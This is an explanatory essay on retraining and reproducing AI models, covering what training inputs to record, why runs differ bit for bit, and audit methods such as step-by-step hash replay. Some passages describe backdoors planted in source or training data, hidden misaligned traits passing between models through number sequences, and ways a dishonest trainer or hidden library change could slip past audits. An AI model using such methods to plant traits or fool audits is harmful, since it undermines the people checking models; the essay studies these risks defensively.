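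The rates are much lower for Python packages. Jens Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, using two rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's matched the published files exactly. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used equivalent source. This weaker test is useful where exact matches are rare, but its users have to trust its rules for deciding which differences are harmless.

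### When the source itself is bad

A matching build proves that a program corresponds to the stated source code, as translated by the stated tools. It doesn't show that the source is good. If the shop's specification limits each server to 50 connections, every image built from it will have that limit, and a perfect match won't stop the site from failing on Friday night. Likewise, if a programmer adds a backdoor to the source before the build, every matching build will contain it.

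It also matters which source the builders used. In 2024, attackers put a backdoor into xz, a widely used compression tool, and hid part of it in the archive that Linux distributions downloaded. That part wasn't in the public repository, where most people would read the code. Two builders who started from the archive could have produced identical backdoored programs. Yan Li and colleagues have since developed a way to match released archives with the repository versions they came from. The usual method, which relies on version labels, failed for 15% of the 2,984 Python packages they tested.

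Reproducible builds are useful for ordinary software because people can read the source. If rebuilding the source produces the same program, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the source has learned something about the program. Hatta wants a similar check for AI models, in which outsiders would test whether the claimed code and data produce the released weights. But a model's source includes trillions of tokens of text, more than any group of reviewers could read. If the developer in the medicine example repeated its training exactly, the weights would match, and the new model would give the same bad advice.

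## What would have to be kept to rebuild a model?

In 2026 the developers of Apertus, a family of openly documented language models from Swiss public research institutions, threw away part of a training run (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). They were training an existing 8-billion-weight model further on text, images and audio. The text was scattered across personal folders on a supercomputer, with no single list of what the corpus contained. The scripts that launched the run found only part of it and gave no warning that they had left out the better English web pages, the mathematics and the code. The team had also doubled the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The model got worse at handling text and its test scores didn't recover, so the team went back to the stored Apertus 1.0 weights and started again with the right files and the old learning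 rate.

That was retraining from a checkpoint. It was possible because the same people still had the starting weights and could work out what the recipe should have been. A developer who wants to do this two years after training a model needs a record made during the original training.

### The inputs and how to record them

Hatta proposes seven requirements for reproducible AI systems. The first is a complete, machine-readable list of everything that determined the trained model. The table below starts from that list and adds the inputs used in post-training.

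| Input | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Code | The exact version of the training program and of every script that collected, filtered or divided up the text |
| Documents | The texts themselves, or a list with a hash for each file and an archive that still holds the files |
| Document order | The rule and seed that produced the order, and the position reached at each checkpoint |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and so on, including any changes during the run |
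| Random state | The seeds, and the internal state of each random-number generator at each checkpoint |
| Software and hardware | Versions of libraries, compilers and drivers, the models of chip, and the network between them |
| Optimizer state | The running totals for every weight, at full precision |
| Reward models | Their weights, their instructions, and the software that ran them |
| Human ratings | Every rating, the answers it compared, and the instructions to the raters |
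| Reinforcement-learning environments | The tasks, tests and tools, with an image of the machine that ran them |

Most of these take little space. Even the order of the documents doesn't have to be stored in full, because a program can recreate it from a seed as long as nobody alters the list of documents. Xu and colleagues froze the list before each stage for this reason. Their sampling plan depended on the whole list, so adding a dataset partway through would have made the program repeat some documents and skip others, again without warning.

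Optimizer state is bulkier, but a developer doesn't always need it. Xu and colleagues reset it when they added images and audio, because the new parts of the network had none, and again at each of the four steps that lengthened the text the model could handle. Anyone repeating the work from one of those points needs only the weights. But the team kept the optimizer state when it moved its 70-billion-weight run to more machines in the middle of a stage, because starting afresh would have changed the course of the run. The usual method of redistributing the state failed, so the engineers did it by hand. The boundaries between stages are therefore convenient places to keep checkpoints.

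Hatta's second requirement is a training process that gives identical results from identical inputs or, where that is impractical, a stated tolerance and a statistical test of whether results fall within it. The third is a precise description of the software and hardware, or replacement software that removes the differences between machines. The fourth is that independent bodies retrain published models, or at least run them again, and publish hashes of the results.

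The fifth and sixth concern systems that modify themselves. Such a system would need a signed, append-only log of every change it made to its own code and every dataset it produced or selected for its own use. Its modified training code would also have to remain reproducible, which Hatta calls a research target because no existing design has been shown to achieve it. The seventh is affordability. Hatta accepts that it would be unreasonable to demand that the largest models be fully retrained at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild only samples of a run.

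### A sample record

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the pretraining of a small model designed so that outsiders can check any step. A shortened record of the pretraining might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations |
| Seed | 42 |
| Data | 450.5 billion tokens: DCLM-Baseline 66.7%, FineWeb-Edu 13.3%, The Stack v2 12.0%, Proof-Pile-2 8.0% |
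| Filters | FineWeb-Edu pages with an educational score of at least 3; permissively licensed code files of at most 1 MB; no empty documents |
| Batches | 768 sequences of 4,096 tokens until token 4 billion, then 1,152 until 360 billion, then 2,304 until 400 billion |
| Optimizer | AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight |
| Learning rate | Rises to 0.00045 over 667 steps, then falls gradually to a tenth of that |
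| Hardware | 48 Nvidia H100 chips |
| Interruptions | Seven segments, each restarted from a checkpoint |
| Skipped steps | 10 of 80,957, after two batches that would have changed the weights too sharply |
| Saved at each checkpoint | Weights, optimizer state, documents used from each source, generator state, leftover text |

The skipped steps are easy to overlook, but someone who replayed every batch exactly, without the rule for skipping, would end up with different weights.

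The record fits on a page, and the checkpoints take up most of the storage. An Open-1B checkpoint stores each weight in 2 bytes and each of that weight's two averages in 4 bytes. That is 10 bytes per weight, or about 16 gigabytes per checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the whole run takes about 13 terabytes. A single checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would take 10 terabytes in the same format, so its developer would probably keep far fewer.

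### Judges, tests and people

Post-training is harder to record because it involves other models, outside services and people. *Olmo 3* describes using reinforcement learning to improve general conversation, with a second model, Qwen3 32B, scoring each answer between 0 and 1. The instructions given to Qwen3 32B were published, but the scores also depend on its weights, its input and output length limits, and whether it reasons before answering (this was switched off).

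For programming tasks, the reward came from running the model's code against tests on AWS Lambda, a rented computing service. Some tests penalized slow programs, so the same code might pass on one machine and fail on another. A rebuild would need the tests, the time limits and a similar machine.

Even the software that produces the model's answers affects training. In *Olmo 3*, one program generated the answers and another adjusted the weights. The two calculated slightly different probabilities for the same text, and the training formula corrected for the difference. Replacing the first program with a newer version would therefore change the training recipe.

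Some decisions are never recorded in a settings file. At the end of supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo developers had several candidates trained with different learning rates. They compared test scores, asked each candidate a set of informal questions, and made the final model from a weighted average of two of them. Anyone repeating this stage would need to know which two candidates were averaged and with what weights.

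### Inputs that are hard to store

Some documents may no longer be available or permissible to use by the time a developer wants to retrain. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automatic collectors to stay away. When an owner opts out, the Apertus developers also drop copies of the site collected in earlier years. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first generation, notes that this rule removed more English text than text in other languages.

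The same filter, run on the same old web crawl, can therefore give a smaller corpus in 2026 than it did in 2025. To repeat the 2025 run exactly, the team would have to train on pages whose owners have since refused to allow it. Continuing to train the 2025 weights, which is how the team made Apertus 1.5, avoids using those pages again but doesn't undo their earlier effect. A full rebuild from the smaller corpus would undo it, but the resulting model would differ from the original by design. A developer may be free to do this kind of rebuild but not an exact repeat.

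The record also has to include the wording of such a rule. For MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with pictures, Xu and colleagues calculated that keeping only sites listed in an existing robots.txt database would discard roughly 96% of the material. Dropping only the sites known to have opted out removed about 2%.

Hatta lists further obstacles to sharing data, including personal information, copyright, and laws that let developers collect text for analysis but not pass it on. These mostly prevent developers from publishing the data, so a developer that can lawfully keep a private copy can still retrain from it, although outsiders can't check the result.

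Data can also disappear by accident. The supercomputer's automatic clean-up deleted parts of the prepared Apertus corpus midway through the project. The team regenerated them using the preparation scripts it had kept for every dataset. The scripts would have been useless if the original files had also disappeared from the sources the team had downloaded them from.

Live web tools cause a different problem. Suppose a model learns through reinforcement learning to answer medical questions by searching the web. The developer can save every page those searches returned, but a retrained model will run different searches, and the archive will have no results for them. Xu and colleagues trained on recorded tool sessions in their fine-tuning stage. Recordings don't change, but a model trained on them learns only from searches it didn't choose itself.

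Human ratings have the same limitation. Each rater compared particular answers, and a retrained model will write different ones. The developer can use the old ratings to train a reward model again, or keep the reward model itself. If the new model's answers are unlike anything the raters saw, the developer has to hire raters again, and the new raters may disagree with the old ones even when given the same instructions.

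### Text written by earlier models

Much post-training text now comes from other models. For *Olmo 3*'s reasoning models, QwQ-32B answered many programming problems up to 16 times each, and GPT-4.1 wrote tests to decide which answers to keep. DeepSeek R1 wrote the reasoning for conversation and safety examples. For a later stage, the developers paired answers from Qwen3 32B with worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B, so that the model would learn from the contrast.

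Storing this text is enough to repeat the training, but correcting the text may require the models that wrote it. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4.1's weights, so the Olmo developers can't store a copy of that model. *Olmo 3* documents its own data in unusual detail, but no one can fully inspect where this text came from, because the developers of the Qwen models, which wrote some of it, haven't published their pretraining data.

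Traces of earlier models are sometimes visible in the training data. Xu and colleagues found the name of another model, EuroLLM, in conversations they had planned to train on, and had three other models write new answers under the Apertus name. Some image captions contained fragments of the instructions given to the model that wrote them, and the pretrained Apertus model occasionally repeated those instructions. The Olmo developers filtered out mentions of other AI companies and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

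Filters like these can only remove what somebody knows to look for. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, tested whether a trait could get past them. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. When they trained a student model on those numbers, it also came to favor owls, even when the researchers had removed references to the trait. Broadly misaligned behavior passed to the student in the same way.

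*Subliminal Learning*, the researchers' summary, adds that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. If so, Qwen's text shouldn't pass hidden traits to *Olmo 3* this way. The risk is greater for a developer that trains on text from its own earlier releases.

Suppose the developer whose model gives bad advice about a medicine deletes the faulty batch and returns to the base model. By then, the faulty release has written 200,000 practice conversations for the current recipe. None of them is about medicine, but the faulty release and the rebuilt model share a base, so the bad advice could return through those conversations, much as Thompson's corrupted compiler put its hidden rules back into a program with clean source code. How likely this is remains uncertain. Nature Asia notes that many of the traits in the study were simple, such as favorite animals, and that the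 mechanism is unclear. Still, it takes little effort to record which model wrote each piece of text. If one of those models turns out to be faulty, a model with a different base can write the replacements, serving a similar purpose to Wheeler's second compiler.

A model can also influence its successors without writing any of their training data. Xu and colleagues first trained an auxiliary version of Apertus 1.5 and gave it eight attempts at each of a large set of problems, mostly mathematical. If it solved a problem at least once, the team included the problem in the final training data without worked reasoning. If it failed all eight times, the team added reasoning that other models had written and the team had checked. Neither released model inherited the auxiliary version's weights, but its results determined which problems in their training data came with worked reasoning. Hatta's fifth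 requirement, written with self-improving systems in mind, would already cover this kind of influence.

### The parts of a release that are not weights

Rebuilding the weights doesn't fully restore what users had. Before a model processes a question, a template arranges the conversation into the format used in training. The template may also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. Apertus 1.5 has a default system prompt with its name and the kinds of input it accepts. The same template has a setting for step-by-step reasoning, and turning it on raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points with the same weights.

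A mistake in these parts can look like a fault in the model. When Xu and colleagues converted checkpoints into another format for testing, the conversion program dropped a setting that helps the model track word positions. The converted models scored lower, and the team at first mistook part of the drop for a real decline in the models.

Anthropic had a larger case in August and early September 2025, when users complained that its Claude models had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the postmortem, in which the company attributed the problems to three separate faults in how it served the models.

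- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some answers from three models in late August and early September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* mentions odd characters and broken code.
- A bug in the compiler for those chips disrupted the step that picks out the likeliest next words, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

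Retraining would not have fixed any of these faults. Rolling back might not have helped either, because Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that one of them also affected the much older Claude Opus 3.

The company had similar trouble in the spring of 2026 with its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt. The line was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal testing. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed that this line had lowered two models' scores by 3%.

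*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's score on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five serving programs, with the weights, prompts and hardware unchanged. Only about 36% of papers that released no code named the serving program used. In Verma's own most extreme test, a model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the lower limit cut off every answer.

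The server operators' methods apply almost unchanged to this part of a release, because templates, system prompts, settings and serving programs are ordinary files. A team can keep them in an image with the weights, test the whole package, and replace it as a unit.

### Does a model's source include its data?

Programmers have long disagreed about what a developer must release to call a program open source, and for AI models the main dispute is whether that includes the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, published one for AI in October 2024. As Hatta summarizes it, a developer must release the code, the weights, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system from the same or similar data, but need not release the data itself.

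The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objects that source code means the form a programmer would prefer to work on, and that a similar dataset is not the original one. Some Debian developers say that most models meeting the definition couldn't even be included in Debian, whose guidelines require source that anyone may redistribute. Hatta, who took part in discussions of the definition, agrees that it doesn't ensure a model can be rebuilt exactly, because similar data will not give identical weights.

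The case for the compromise is that many developers can't legally publish their training data, so a stricter rule would exclude their models even if they were open about everything else. Anyone who only wants to adapt a model can also train the released weights further without the original text.

The critics have the better argument about rebuilding, though. A second company that received only a description of the medicine developer's data, such as "40,000 question-and-answer pairs from public health websites", could collect 40,000 similar pairs and train a similar model, but it couldn't find the faulty batch or tell whether its own collection contained the same errors. A developer can remove particular examples only if it has them, whether or not anyone publishes them.

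### What open projects publish, and what a signature records

A few projects publish nearly everything. The Olmo 3 release includes the training text for each stage, the larger pools the developers selected it from, the code, the logs and all the intermediate checkpoints. The Apertus 1.5 release includes the weights, major intermediate checkpoints, code, and a public spreadsheet of datasets with their versions and licenses. The paper *Olmo 3* lists Marin, a Stanford project, as a fully open model, and Donaghy and colleagues confirm that Marin releases its data and recipe with its weights.

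Outsiders do use these materials. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) draws on 42 saved states of an Olmo 3 model, from before the first step of pretraining to the finished base model. The highest of the three classes in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Hatta points out that even a release with all 17 of the framework's components doesn't guarantee that a rebuild will match the original.

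A publisher can put new files under an old name, so the name alone doesn't identify a checkpoint. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which compares models at successive stages of post-training, therefore lists a hash for the exact version of each model downloaded.

Model signing adds a publisher's identity to the hash. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a signing tool for models in April 2025. The tool hashes each of a model's files and signs the list of hashes, so a user can check that nobody has altered the files since. But, as with SolarWinds' signed program, the signature contains no evidence about the data or code that produced the files. To provide that evidence, the developer would also have to hash and sign the inputs to each stage while it was running, and somebody else would have to be able to repeat at least part of the work.

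## Can a training run be repeated bit for bit?

A developer who kept every input and ran the training again would usually still get slightly different weights. Computers round most of the numbers they calculate, and the result of a long sum depends on when the rounding happens.

A computer rounds after every addition, so grouping the same numbers differently can change the total. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example in single precision, which keeps about seven digits. Adding 0.000001 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the small number is lost to rounding in the first addition. Subtracting before adding gives 0.000001.

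Errors of this size rarely affect a model's quality. But each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit carries into every later step. It also gives the finished file a different hash.

### Where the differences come from

The company Gensyn designed Open-1B's training to give the same results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most developers use for training.) Donaghy and colleagues describe the differences they had to remove.

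Most of the differences came from long sums. An ordinary processor might add a list of numbers from one end to the other, while a GPU splits the list among thousands of small processing units and combines their partial sums. Different GPUs split it differently. Even a single GPU may give different results between runs, because the fastest programs let each group of units add its part as soon as it finishes, and the finishing order varies. Gensyn's library of operations, RepOps, makes every chip add in the same fixed order, even where another order would be faster.

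Chips also differ in how they calculate *a* × *b* + *c*. A fused operation rounds once, at the end, whereas separate operations round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129, so the fused operation gives 0.0029. Separate operations round the product to 1.51 and give 0. Compilers choose between the two methods automatically and make different choices for different chips. RepOps always uses separate operations.

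Some differences are more obscure. To average results from six machines, an ordinary processor divides by six, but Nvidia's software multiplies by a stored, rounded value of 1/6. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while the other chips keep them by default. Donaghy and colleagues made every chip replace these numbers with zero, because they generally adopt the behavior of the least capable hardware.

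Using the same random seed isn't enough either. A processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each have their own random-number generator, so a seed of 42 gives three different sequences. On a GPU, the numbers can also depend on how the program divides the work. Open-1B's generator calculates the number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so neither the chip nor the division of work affects the number.

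Changing the number of GPUs used for training can change the order of the training text. Ordinary data-loading programs shuffle text separately for each GPU, so using fewer GPUs changes which documents end up in the same batch. Open-1B's loader instead arranges all the text into one numbered sequence of fixed-length windows before dividing it up. With *R* GPUs, window *m* goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of *m* divided by *R*. Window 50 goes to GPU 2 with 48 GPUs and to GPU 18 with 32, but it belongs to the same training step in both cases.

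The network matters too, because GPUs in different machines have to add their results together. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. If a network card fails, the communication software may reroute the data, which changes the order of addition. The researchers ran one training configuration over five network layouts and got different values for the loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. Changing the number of GPUs from 64 to 128 affected the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

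### The same machine or any machine

Determinism means getting the same result every time on the same hardware and software. PyTorch and similar libraries have settings for this. Bitwise reproducibility also requires the same result, to the last bit, on different hardware. A training run may repeat perfectly on one model of GPU and give a different but equally repeatable result on another.

In reproducible-build terms, determinism alone makes the chip part of the build environment, so anyone who wants to check the result, including the original developer, needs the same kind of chip. If the medicine developer replaces its GPUs two years after training a model, it may no longer be able to repeat the run exactly, even with a complete record of everything else.

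### Checking Open-1B one step at a time

Gensyn trained Open-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights, on six machines with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. The run took 29.5 days, 27.8 of them spent training. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and recorded a hash for every step, covering the text, weights, optimizer state and gradients (the rates the optimizer uses to adjust each weight) on each GPU.

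To audit a step, someone loads the saved state and has one computer do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn.

1. For each GPU's share of the text, the computer calculates the gradients and adds them up.
2. It adds the totals for the eight GPUs in each machine, always in the same order.
3. It combines the six machines' totals in the order the cluster used, which is ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).
4. It averages the result, updates the weights and compares the new state with the published hash.

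An auditor's computer can be an ordinary PC, an Apple computer or a machine with a consumer Nvidia GPU. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a single eight-GPU machine, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and almost two and a half years to replay the whole run. They therefore propose that many people each check a few steps. If every step correctly turns one published state into the next, the whole run is correct, even if no single person has replayed all of it. A step halfway between two checkpoints takes longer to audit, because the auditor must first replay the steps since the previous checkpoint.

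Restarts during the run tested the method. Each time the team restarted from a checkpoint, the cluster repeated some steps it had already completed. The team compared the old and new hashes for those steps to confirm that training had resumed correctly.

A complete audit would show that nobody had trained the model on undisclosed data. Donaghy and colleagues argue that earlier methods, which compared results only approximately, could miss a backdoor because a few examples may be enough to plant one. As with a matching software build, the disclosed source may still be bad. The audit also depends on RepOps, which they describe as proprietary, so a change hidden in that library could pass every audit, like the one hidden in Thompson's compiler.

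The headline figure of about a fivefold slowdown comes from running two programs on the same six machines with the same recipe. An optimized PyTorch program processed 1,136,000 tokens a second, and the reproducible program processed 217,500. Neither number includes hashing, which the released run did at every step. With hashing, the reproducible program slowed to 169,400 tokens a second, so PyTorch was almost seven times as fast. Gensyn expects to remove most of the time added by hashing by calculating the hashes on the GPUs.

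The slow network between the machines also narrowed the fivefold gap, because it slowed PyTorch more than it slowed the reproducible program. On one machine, PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast as the reproducible program. Gensyn had already saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. With the more usual 16-bit numbers, the reproducible program was about 12 times slower than PyTorch on one machine.

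Partly because of this overhead, Open-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. It averaged 25.4 on a set of tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. A company competing on quality is unlikely to accept that tradeoff for a large model, at least until the reproducible operations become much faster.

### When the hardware stays the same

Determinism adds much less overhead when the hardware matches. Qiang and colleagues explain that most operations in training need little change, because a single group of processing units usually carries out each sum from start to finish. Attention, which lets each token draw on information from other tokens, is harder to make deterministic. In its backward pass, the stage of training that calculates gradients, many groups of units contribute to the same gradients.

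FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for attention, has a deterministic mode that makes the groups add their contributions in a fixed order, so groups that finish early have to wait. According to Qiang and colleagues, this can reduce the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. The effect on a whole training step is smaller, since the figure covers only that pass.

The DASH program reduces the waiting by changing where each group starts. Suppose four groups must each contribute to four gradients, A, B, C and D. If they all begin with A, three have to wait. DASH starts each group on a different gradient and then moves every group to the next one, so no two groups need the same gradient at once. The results are still added in the same order in every run. This schedule and others like it made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

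*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removes the need for a fixed order of addition by using whole numbers, whose sum is the same however they are grouped. If a program converts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 into 100, 200 and 300 thousandths, their sum is 600 thousandths in any order.

FoldAttention does this with gradients. It calculates an upper bound *B* on the sum of the absolute values of the contributions to a gradient. It uses *B* to choose a scale *α*, a power of two small enough that the scaled sum will fit into a 32-bit integer. It multiplies each contribution by *α*, rounds the results to whole numbers, and adds them in whatever order they arrive. Then it divides the total by *α*. The rounding loses some accuracy, but on data from a real training run the gradients' overall error matched FlashAttention-3's to three digits.

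Achanta then trained a language model with a billion weights. The time for a full training step was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic attention programs. Three runs of 2,000 steps from the same random starting weights ended bit-for-bit identical, and the model was about as good as those trained with other programs. These tests used one H100 GPU, so they don't cover the sums that a cluster performs across its network.

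*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applied exact replay to larger models. In its example, a client pays a company to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the company did the work. The company records the training state as it goes and commits to that record with hashes before it learns which steps the client will check. The client repeats those steps and compares the results. Requiring an exact match is safer than allowing a tolerance, since a dishonest company could stay within the tolerance at every step and still change the model a lot over the whole run.

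The training runs used a method called LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. All 2,100 replayed steps matched the original training exactly. Of these, 900 were on a 7-billion-weight model, 900 on an 8-billion-weight model and 300 on a 14-billion-weight model. The replays used the same type of GPU and the same software as the original training.

In a separate test, they planted two false reports and a skipped update in a 100-step run. The checking program picked ten steps to examine, favoring those with unusual readings. It accepted seven and then rejected step 35, whose report listed the weights as unchanged. Separate checks caught the other two faults.

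Checking only some steps can easily miss a false one, however. If one of 200 steps is false and the client checks ten at random, the probability of picking the false one is 5%. If ten steps are false, the probability of picking at least one of them is about 41%.

| Work | What repeats exactly | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Pretraining steps of a 1.6-billion-weight model | Different makes of chip | About 5 times that of optimized PyTorch, before hashing |
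| Qiang and colleagues | Attention's backward pass | Same type of GPU | Up to 37.9% of the pass's speed in FlashAttention-3, which DASH partly recovers |
| Achanta | 2,000 steps of a 1-billion-weight model | One H100 GPU | Step time within 0.5% of nondeterministic programs |
| Xia and colleagues | 2,100 fine-tuning steps at 7 to 14 billion weights | Same type of GPU | 13.4% to 49.9% more running time at 7 billion weights, including record-keeping |
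| Zheng and colleagues | ByteDance's production training | Same GPUs and communication settings | Less than 0.01% of step time |

The same-hardware figures vary widely, partly because the teams did different amounts of engineering. ByteDance rewrote some operations itself and kept the communication pattern between GPUs constant. In Xia and colleagues' tests, the overhead rose with the length of the training examples, from 13.4% at 512 tokens to 49.9% at 2,048, and nearly all of it came from switching to deterministic operations. The low figures suggest that a large developer with its own specialists can train deterministically with almost no overhead, while a smaller one using standard settings may see a large slowdown.

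I think the main benefit of determinism for a developer planning to retrain is that it allows a test of the stored recipe that takes little compute. Before removing the faulty batch, the medicine developer could load the base model, replay the first 100 steps of the original post-training, and compare the result with a hash saved at the time. A match would be good evidence that it had kept the right code, settings and data for those steps. If a script had silently left out some of the text, as happened to the Apertus team, the hashes would differ as soon as the missing text affected a batch. Without determinism, the developer couldn't easily tell whether a mismatch came from a missing file or from ordinary rounding differences.

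### Replaying steps to find faulty chips

Large developers already replay training steps, but to look for silent data corruption, which occurs when a damaged chip returns a wrong answer without an error message. The corruption may make the loss jump suddenly, or it may have no visible effect.

In earlier training runs, Google sometimes needed many hours to find a machine that was corrupting the computation, and then had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster method, in which the system immediately repeats any step with suspicious readings and compares checksums from each chip. It replayed about 0.25% of steps during the run, and 6% of those replays revealed a hardware error, which is roughly one in every 6,700 steps.

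Without determinism, these hardware faults are hard to tell apart from software bugs. ByteDance's engineers once started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. Because of a defective GPU, the loss jumped in the first two runs, was normal in the next two, and jumped again in several later runs, at different steps each time.

Zheng and colleagues built a system that divides a suspect cluster into two halves, gives both the same text and compares hashes of their intermediate results. If the hashes differ, at least one half contains a faulty chip. Engineers can remove the suspect machines, resume training within an hour and find the exact GPU later. The system had identified 40 defective GPUs by July 2026, when the paper appeared. ByteDance found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of them, because many chips failed only on particular operations and numbers. Some gave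 a wrong result in every replay, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million. ByteDance keeps deterministic settings on during normal training and reports that this has cut debugging time by 70%.

Another ByteDance system, described in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), looks for errors while training continues. Training programs often calculate the same thing twice to save memory, and the system checks that the two results are identical. It also adds up the results of large multiplications in two different ways, and repeats any calculation where the totals disagree by more than rounding would explain. These checks slowed training by 0.86%. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Most of the incidents had not triggered the training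 software's own alarms.

If a damaged chip corrupted a step in the original run and nobody noticed, the released weights contain the effects of the error, so a replay on working chips would produce different weights even if it followed the recipe correctly. Hashes for every step, like Open-1B's, would at least show where the two runs first differed.

### Reinforcement learning and its timing

Open-1B is a base model, and Xia and colleagues fine-tuned on a fixed set of examples. In both cases the training text existed before the run began. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers during the run and is trained on them, so a rounding difference can change the training data.

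Tiny numerical differences can soon change what a model writes. Achanta had Qwen3-8B write text by always choosing the likeliest next token. Changing only the program that calculated attention changed the text after a median of 49 to 90 tokens, even among programs of similar accuracy. The texts diverged where two tokens had almost equal probabilities and a tiny numerical difference changed which one ranked first. The model then based the rest of its text on a different token.

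Developers often make reinforcement learning asynchronous to save time. One group of machines generates answers while another trains on those already finished, and neither waits for the other. Suppose a long answer arrives just in time for training step 500 in the original run. In the repeat, a busy network delays it by a few seconds, and it goes into step 501. Step 500 now uses a different batch and produces different weights, which are then used to generate the next answers. Deterministic arithmetic and fixed random seeds can't prevent this, because they don't control network delays.

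The developer can avoid part of the problem by saving every answer, the version of the weights that produced it, and the training step that used it. The training machines can then repeat their work from the saved answers without generating new ones, which is enough to check the weight updates. But checking that the model really produced those answers requires generating them again and getting the same text.

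That is difficult because the machines that write answers process many requests together, in batches whose size keeps changing. The program may divide its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. A question can therefore get slightly different probabilities, and sometimes a different answer, depending on which other questions the machine happens to be handling. Batch-invariant inference prevents this by dividing the sums in the same way for every batch. (Inference is the use of a model to produce answers.)

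Achanta tested this on attention by running a request alone and then in a batch of 32. Several widely used programs gave identical results when they repeated the same batch, but the request's result changed when it ran alone. FlashAttention-4 matched exactly in both tests. FoldAttention also matched in both once Achanta kept the way it divided the text constant. With the best constant setting for each model, it ran between 2% faster and 6% slower than normal. The setting becomes part of the training recipe, since a different value gives different bits.

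Those overheads cover attention only, and the rest of the model has to be batch-invariant too. The number of GPUs that share the model can also affect the sums. Zheng and colleagues mention a system called TBIK that addresses this by making matrix multiplication and the addition across GPUs deterministic.

Developers who use reinforcement learning have another reason to want batch invariance. If the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them computed exactly the same probabilities, a training formula like Olmo 3's would not need to correct for the difference. To be repeated, an asynchronous run would still need a log of which answers arrived at which step, because batch invariance doesn't reproduce the timing.

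## How much does a model change when it is trained again from the same recipe?

Two models trained from the same recipe usually get similar test scores but disagree on many individual questions. If they behaved the same and only their weights differed, the difference would matter as little as a date embedded in a compiled program.

### Average scores

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared fifty pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size, the runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the way the program grouped the text into batches. Average accuracy was similar from seed to seed, with two exceptions. Both were 410-million-weight models whose loss had jumped during training.

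Individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer and *c* is the share expected by chance. Pairs of finished models with different seeds scored about 0.5. If a test has four options and the models choose each equally often, *c* is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of the questions. Models this small often give several options similar probabilities, so larger models may agree more.

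Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights each for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). The models were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The table gives the spread of their final scores on five tests.

| Test | Number of questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation across the ten runs (points) |
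|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
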